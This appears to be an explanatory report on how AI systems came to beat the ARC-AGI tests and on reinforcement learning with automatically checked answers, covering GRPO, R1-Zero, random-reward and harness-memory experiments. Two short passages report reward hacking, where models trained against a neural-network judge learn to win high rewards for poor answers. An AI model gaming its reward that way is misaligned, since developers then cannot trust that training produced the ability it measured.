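AI systems caught up with the average tester between December 2025 and early 2026, about a year after launch, and had nearly caught up with the testers taken together by the end of 2026.

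The offline contest trailed the commercial models by several months. Its target was 85% on the private set. In 2026, the test's last year in the contest, the top score would win the grand prize even if it fell short of the target (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Four teams reached it. The foundation released the results on 4 December, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% the previous year. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden tasks.

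The contest limits make this a different achievement from GPT-5.5's, because entrants have to publish their code and run everything on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used a compressed version of an openly available language model and ran in twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors, a fairly small data-centre type. Anyone with a few such processors can now get a score on ARC-AGI-2 that no system, however expensive, could get when the test came out.

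### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the third test, the set of games without instructions, started even lower. When it launched on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. The human score is again collective, since ARC Prize kept a game if at least two testers had completed it.

| Date | System | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% | Not given |
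| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Not given |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not given |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high, by OpenAI's test |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

In May, the two best-known models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were still failing almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of their games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the target pattern, and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout,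 an arcade classic, and wasted its moves as a result.

Winning one level didn't always help with the next. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described as very high compared with other AI systems but very low compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) disputed the score because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When that reasoning was kept, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the paint game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied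 that testing every company under identical conditions made the scores comparable. It has since agreed to publish both kinds of score. That summer, ARC Prize still described the games as hard for AI when it announced its first mid-contest award.

By September this description was out of date. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning level. With OpenAI's settings, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

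Astra's efficiency is more striking than its near-perfect score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not picked for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's settings, Astra beat that median on nearly every level and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The comparison is fairly demanding because the median excludes everyone who gave up. In 2019, Chollet complained that AI systems needed far more practice than people to learn anything, but on these games, at least, the best system now needs less.

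AI still costs more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $140 per game even if the semi-private set had contained all 135 of the test's games. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted.

Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with OpenAI's settings, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%, and Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. Nobody won the contest's $700,000 grand prize.

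### How long each test lasted

A score of 85%, the contest target for ARC-AGI-2, is a convenient mark for comparing the three.

| Test | Launched | First score of at least 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | o3-preview, Dec 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Just over a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's settings, Sep 2026 | About six months |

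This sequence supports only limited conclusions. ARC-AGI-1 appeared before GPT-3, and for most of its five years no language model could do much on any reasoning test. By the time the later tests appeared, AI systems already reasoned fairly well, and far more people were trying to beat the tests. By the end of 2025, all four of the big American AI developers were reporting ARC results when they released models (ARC Prize, 2025). The contest grew from 1,455 teams in 2025 to 8,466 in 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness had not reached 85% after more than eight months.

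Still, ARC Prize built each replacement to expose what models at the time could not do. If those weaknesses had been deep, the extra attention should not have been enough to remove them within a year.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. After each success, it has said that the system had not reached AGI, but its reasons have changed.

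In December 2024, Chollet's main reason for not calling o3-preview AGI was that it still failed puzzles that people found easy. He expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and said AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A year later, ARC Prize objected that reasoning models still depended on what the underlying model already knew, in a way that human reasoning does not. It also suspected that familiarity with ARC-style data was helping the models, though it could not tell how much.

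GPT-6 Astra then beat ARC-AGI-3, whose games need no outside knowledge. In September, the foundation replied that it had never claimed that a perfect score would prove AGI, and that the games are far simpler and more closed than the real world.

That is a sound reason for not inferring general intelligence from a high ARC score. It is also a weaker claim than the earlier ones, because it includes no example of a task the systems fail. Chollet's criterion has also become harder to apply in the foundation's favour, because many people would find the next test hard too. That test, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is meant to measure whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

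## Training experiments with automatically checked answers

A large amount of reinforcement learning set o1 apart from GPT-4o, but OpenAI described that training only in outline. The best public account of such training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published a recipe in January 2025 along with its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. Experiments with this method help explain how a score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. Researchers still disagree about how far this training gives a model new abilities.

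### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, using this method alone. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe, they started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The prompt only told it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. Each training step went as follows:

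1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave every attempt a reward. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding it ran the submitted program on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the required layout, which counted as much as the one for a correct answer.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage.
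4. The algorithm adjusted the network so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage became more likely, and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

To keep updates small, the algorithm capped how far one update could change the probability of any token and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps during the 10,400-step run.

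The algorithm's name is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group are correct.

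The reward reinforces every token in a correct attempt equally, including those in a pointless detour, because it doesn't depend on which steps helped. This works because, over many thousands of attempts, useful steps appear more often in the correct ones.

DeepSeek judged the answers with fixed rules rather than a second neural network. Guo and colleagues had found that a model in long training learns to exploit a neural network judge, getting high rewards for answers that are not good, which researchers call reward hacking.

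### Why learning can start suddenly

If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a training run that discarded such questions.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 0.8%, so the model learns from only about one group in 125. At a success rate of 10%, it is 57%. Each early success therefore makes later ones more likely, which speeds up learning further. A score can stay near zero for most of a training run and then rise sharply without any change in the method.

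In small experiments reported in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing on a task that the starting model never solved, even though two of them ran about five times longer than the others. All four succeeded on a version that the model already solved about 20% of the time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses an idealised model of training on a mixture of short and long problems. It proves that when the long problems are much harder than the short ones, the reward on them stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly.

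The most precise evidence comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained very small language models from scratch on 9 million simulated puzzle games, which let them control exactly what each model knew before reinforcement learning. In a typical game, the player has to open a chest. The key usually works, but in some games only a hammer does. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the simulated games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

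When the switch was rare, each run tended to learn it for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. The chance of learning it rose with the expected number of groups, over the whole run, in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The team calculated this number before training. Runs with about 10 such groups expected had a one in ten chance of learning the skill, those with about 35 had an even chance, and those with about 80 had a nine in ten chance.

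A skill that seems out of reach may only need more training. With the standard budget, no run at one level of rarity learned to switch, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly the number predicted from the count.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If 35 successful groups were also enough in a model that large, a general skill that succeeded once in about 150,000 attempts would have had even odds of taking hold. The real threshold is surely different, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed when they changed the training recipe. But a skill anywhere near that rare would look completely absent in an ordinary test.

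### R1-Zero's scores and o1's compute curves

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per question, slightly above o1's 74.4%. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%. The base model could already answer some questions correctly, so R1-Zero's first successes came early in training.

The chains of thought also grew longer during training, although the training did not reward length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began using "wait" much more often. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment".

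The score jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The average length also rose sharply. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

DeepSeek then used R1, the more polished model it released, to teach smaller ones through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate text that a stronger model has written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the original preprint, reports that the resulting models beat the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same small models. So once one expensive training run has closed a gap, much cheaper models can learn from the model it produced, without having to discover the solutions themselves.

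OpenAI's graphs for o1 show AIME accuracy rising smoothly as compute grows. This is compatible with a sudden start, because an average can hide jumps. If a model learns thirty questions abruptly but at thirty different times, its average score still rises gradually. A curve that is smooth on a logarithmic compute axis can also look abrupt when plotted against time. If accuracy gains a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer who raises compute a hundredfold gets two such gains within a few months if the increase happens that quickly. The graphs cover one model on one contest, so they don't show how much compute other tasks would take.

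### Does this training add ability?

R1-Zero may have improved by learning to solve problems that were beyond it before, or by becoming reliable at problems it had previously solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

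It usually did not. In mathematics, coding and problems with images, the trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model scored on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, as GRPO training continued.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
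|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the model's single-attempt score on the training problems and nearly tripled it on new ones. Over the same period, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

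The base models may have reached some correct answers by lucky guessing. AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the base model had answered correctly. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. They found the same pattern in coding, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing probably inflated the base models' scores somewhat, but it does not explain the result.

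Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this training can achieve. They found that distillation did let a small model solve problems it could not solve before, because it supplies solutions the model would not have found itself. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base, and later work concentrated on that question.

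*Scaling Up RL* reports training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model's single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but single-attempt scores cannot settle a dispute about what the model could already solve before training when given hundreds of attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on an old Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on their tapes. Because the language was new, no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles in this language, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model, as expected, because it gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

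The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Partial credit soon stopped helping, but it had improved the model enough to produce an occasional full solution. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 more steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose sharply, ending near 100% on puzzles held back from training. This is hard to describe as refining an existing skill. Zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't prove that the chance was exactly zero, but the skill was far too rare for plain GRPO to find.

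The same team found limits to how far new skills carried over. On another set of tasks, which involved writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions and on problems that combined skills they had practised separately, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a better training schedule can extend the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. It attributes the usual failure to do this to the hardest problems, where a model most needs new methods but gets no reward to learn from.

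Several experiments from 2026 suggest that what a model can learn from this training depends heavily on which component skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new solutions out of smaller tasks the model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a model may be able to learn a task it has never solved in full if it has the necessary component skills.

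However, a model that has the component skills does not always learn to combine them. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) taught a model to write programs one level deep, then tested whether GRPO would lead it to write programs two levels deep. In four set-ups, the model solved at most 1% of the deeper tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. Rewarding partly correct programs produced no detectable improvement, so the partial credit that worked for Sun and colleagues does not work in every case. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training did lead a model to recombine familiar skills in new ways, but only if it had practised on problems that combined skills as well as on the separate skills.

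In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in a solution the improvement comes from. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model and a GRPO-trained version of it write solutions together. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

| How the solution is written | Score on 120 AIME problems, one attempt |
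|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

A few choices accounted for most of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. This fits the view that the base model already had most of what it needed. But a method that favoured the base model's own most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems, so training did more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. The trained model made some choices that the base model would seldom have made on its own.

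With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had again reduced the model's variety somewhat. The total gain in this experiment was only nine points, so it may be weak evidence about what happened in R1-Zero, which gained 62.

These results narrow the dispute considerably. At the budgets academic groups can afford, the training mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. But partial credit, a better choice of problems or simply more training can also teach skills too rare to show up in a few hundred attempts by the base model. If a model fails with one attempt but often succeeds within 256, and a program can check the answers, further training will probably close much of the gap. The weakness is more likely to last if the model fails all 256 attempts, but Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that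 training can still overcome it.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that had already had extensive mathematical training. They tried several rewards, including some that had nothing to do with the answers, and tested the results on 500 problems from the MATH set. The model scored 49.4% on these problems before this training.

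| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model could not have learned any from it. Its improvement seems to come from something it already tended to do. Before the extra training, it wrote 65% of its solutions in Python, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in over 90% of its solutions.

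Using code more often can account for only part of the gain. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, even a model that used code every time would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points rather than the actual 21.4.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain that random rewards can favour a model's existing habits because GRPO caps the size of each update. With a cap of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise all the way to 1 because the upper limit would be 1.08. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become even more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that training of this kind mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

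Other researchers suspect that such results reflect memorisation or poor measurement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) links them to leaked test questions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how useless rewards can trigger memorised answers inside the network. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many papers on this kind of training underestimate the starting model. Its score often rises when the prompt includes a few worked examples, so training should at least beat that higher score.

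The effect was also narrow. Random rewards generally did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the alternative rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

So a big gain on an older mathematics test, especially from a Qwen model, is weak evidence that training taught the model any mathematics. This doesn't justify dismissing the whole rise in contest scores, because the later gains came from many model families and included new contests, and random rewards had only a weak effect under those conditions.

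### Tasks without a checker

These experiments explain much of the progress on mathematics problems with a definite answer. A capable base model, hard questions, an automatic checker and enough computing power are sufficient to raise an AIME score from 16% to 78%. The experiments do not fully explain the later progress on written proofs, because R1-Zero's reward depended only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked, or even that the answer depends on it. This is consistent with the poor proofs that reasoning models wrote for the USAMO in March 2025.

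DeepSeek trained R1 in stages, which give some idea of how far the gains spread to other work. One stage relied on checked answers, and a later one also used a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a test in which an AI judge compares replies to general requests.

| Stage of R1's training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stage with checked answers | 59.0% | 50.1% |
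| After it | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Before the final stage, with preference rewards added | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After it | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Training on checked answers did much more for mathematics than for general requests. Preference rewards then raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points, so a task can improve quickly without an exact checker. But DeepSeek used those rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, so it could not simply extend the training as it had for mathematics. OpenAI found a similar difference between tasks in 2024, when human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis but not for some language tasks.

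Slow checking also limits training. Guo and colleagues reported little improvement in software engineering over DeepSeek's previous model, because checking each attempt took so long that they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. They expected to fix that with better engineering, but for writing and other work that no program can judge reliably, they called training at scale an open challenge.

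Nearly all of these experiments used problems that a program can mark within seconds or minutes, so they can't show how quickly a model would improve at choosing a research question or running an organisation, where it may take years to judge the result and people may still disagree.

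## Experiments on what raised ARC scores

Reinforcement learning changes a model before anyone tests it, but ARC scores also rose because of what developers did during the test. They trained the model on the puzzle it was solving, ran its answers as code, or let it keep its earlier reasoning. Some researchers changed one of these conditions and kept the model the same. Their results help show how much of a model's failure was due to the test conditions rather than a missing ability.

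### Training on the puzzle itself

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. In test-time training, the solver updates them for each puzzle, using the puzzle's own examples as training data. If a puzzle has three examples, the solver can hide each output in turn and keep the other two examples complete, which gives three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and mirroring the grids in all eight possible ways makes 24, and swapping colours makes thousands more. The model trains briefly on these puzzles and then attempts the real question.

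Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, credit Akyürek and colleagues with showing that practice puzzles like these improve a model's accuracy on ARC. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with the same idea. Their model trained on each puzzle, generated several candidate answers, and ranked them by their probability across rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes the winning scores of both 2024 and 2025 to test-time training.

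Contest entries combine many techniques, so their scores don't isolate the effect of this one. Tiny networks are better evidence because they start with no learned knowledge. Liao and Gu's CompressARC has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. GPT-4o, which was trained on a vast amount of text, scored 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and revises a draft answer up to 16 times, reaches 45%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that got nearly the same score after an hour and a half of training from scratch.

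These networks scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 4% to 8%. But Faisal mentions a later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24.03% on the private set with a model about fifty times as large.

NVARC's team had trained its model on 3.26 million samples before the contest, many of them from synthetic puzzles. To test whether more synthetic puzzles would help, Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 distinct rules and trained NVARC's released model further. No version trained on the new puzzles beat the one they had trained on 1,920 real ARC tasks, which gained only about three points. Even that gain is modest, because scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of about two points. The new puzzles also looked different from real ones. The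 output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of their example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful NVARC's original puzzles were.

A solver can also work without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program search that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's model alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so adding the search may have helped a little, or the difference may be due to chance.

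### Proposing, testing and repairing a program

In a refinement loop, a model proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and tries again. ARC suits this well because the examples come with their answers. Take the invented puzzle described earlier, in which the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one and the smaller one disappears. A loop might go as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the two examples and asks for a Python program that turns each input into its output.
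2. The model writes a program that gives the upper shape the colour of the lower one and deletes the lower one.
3. The harness runs the program on both examples. The first output is right and the second is wrong.
4. The harness returns the wrong grid to the model next to the correct one and asks for a repair.
5. The model rewrites the program to compare the sizes of the shapes, and the new version passes both examples.
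6. The harness runs that program on the test input and submits the result.

The check in step 3 can accept a wrong program. A program that merely listed the colour changes would also pass both examples, but it would fail on the test grid, which has different colours.

Ryan Greenblatt used a system of this kind in June 2024, three months before o1. It had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its score as 43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set and its cost as $40,000. GPT-4o alone scored 5% on that set. So part of what reasoning models seemed to add in late 2024 could already be had by paying for thousands of attempts per puzzle from a model without reasoning training.

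The company Poetiq did something similar for ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, its system also monitors its own progress and decides when to stop. This loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the semi-private set from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reported 75% on the public set a month later, using GPT-5.2 at under $8 per task.

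The advantage was gone by spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored higher for less money without an outside loop. Chollet and colleagues had expected developers to build such improvements into their own products. They also saw signs that long chains of thought already worked as loops, in which models often rechecked an idea and looked for alternatives. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

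### What a small offline system needs

The 2026 contest shows how much engineers can get out of a single openly available model. Frieder built entries for both contest tracks on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the ARC-AGI-2 entry, several agents independently write and test programs, each in its own workspace. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

Fitting the model onto the contest machine was a large part of the work. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters, which would take about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four permitted graphics processors have only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to recover lost accuracy. A second, smaller model sped up the output by drafting text for the main one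 to check. One selected entry per track also used weights from further reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score of 87.22%.

Nguyen and Trinh also gave the same model a tool for checking programs, under the same hardware and time limits, and scored 56.67%. Their work with a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, helps explain such large differences. They raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing its time better. They capped the length of each chain of thought, gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second, and had the model write a program to check against the examples. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model with no time limit, so the low starting score came largely from the twelve-hour limit.

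On ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents test their guesses about the game a few moves at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can still read when the earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's context window (the text it can process at once). The model's weights don't change during play. This system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

### Reading the grid or finding the rule

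A person sees an ARC-AGI-3 screen as a picture, but a language model usually gets it as 4,096 numbers in a row, so two cells that touch vertically are 64 positions apart. A model might fail because it can't reconstruct the picture, even if it could have worked out the rule.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that this is the main obstacle. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of one game, varying how the screen was presented. In the last condition, the model could write code.

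| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| An image | 12–24 |
| An image and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |
| Human baseline | About 10 |

The differences are big, but Banwait ran each condition only once, on one easy level. In a second test on a harder level, the model ran out of moves when it had only screenshots, and won in six actions when it also had a briefing that explained what each object was and how the game worked. Discovering those things is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, so the result shows that the model could carry out a plan once it knew the rules, but not that its trouble was with seeing.

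Other results from the same study also suggest that the main difficulty is finding the rule. Banwait wrote software that describes each screen to the model, and tried it on 23 games that had played no part in its design. It reconstructed every grid correctly, but correctly identified what objects were for only 6% to 50% of the time. On the public games, turning the descriptions on raised the average efficiency score from 59.4% to 63.5%, a smaller gain than would be expected if perception were the main problem. On the hidden games, the full system scored 16.53%. Frieder's system scored far higher with the same base model, also running on one graphics processor for nine hours, but the two systems differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

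GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed in a similar way in May 2026. They often identified what an action did but not its purpose. The format of the grid can waste a model's effort, and it may have decided the outcome on that one level. But OpenAI nearly tripled a score by changing what the model could remember, while still sending each screen as text.

### Memory between moves

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how much ARC Prize's standard harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by deleting the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its visible replies, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about forty full screens.

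OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and instead of dropping the old part of the conversation, it used compaction, in which the model summarises that part and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness also put GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation it had not been trained for.

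OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate their effects using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

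Summaries alone recovered most of the gap, as long as the harness also included a sentence inviting the model to take notes. But each number in the table comes from one run per game. Two runs of one game with identical settings scored 58 and 18, so the individual steps are uncertain. Lencevicius also chose games where the two official harnesses were already known to give very different results.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows when memory matters. A small OpenAI model had to use a fact from earlier in an episode after the harness had dropped it. The model succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, which is about as often as by guessing. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can sometimes rediscover a lost rule by experimenting, but every extra action lowers its score.

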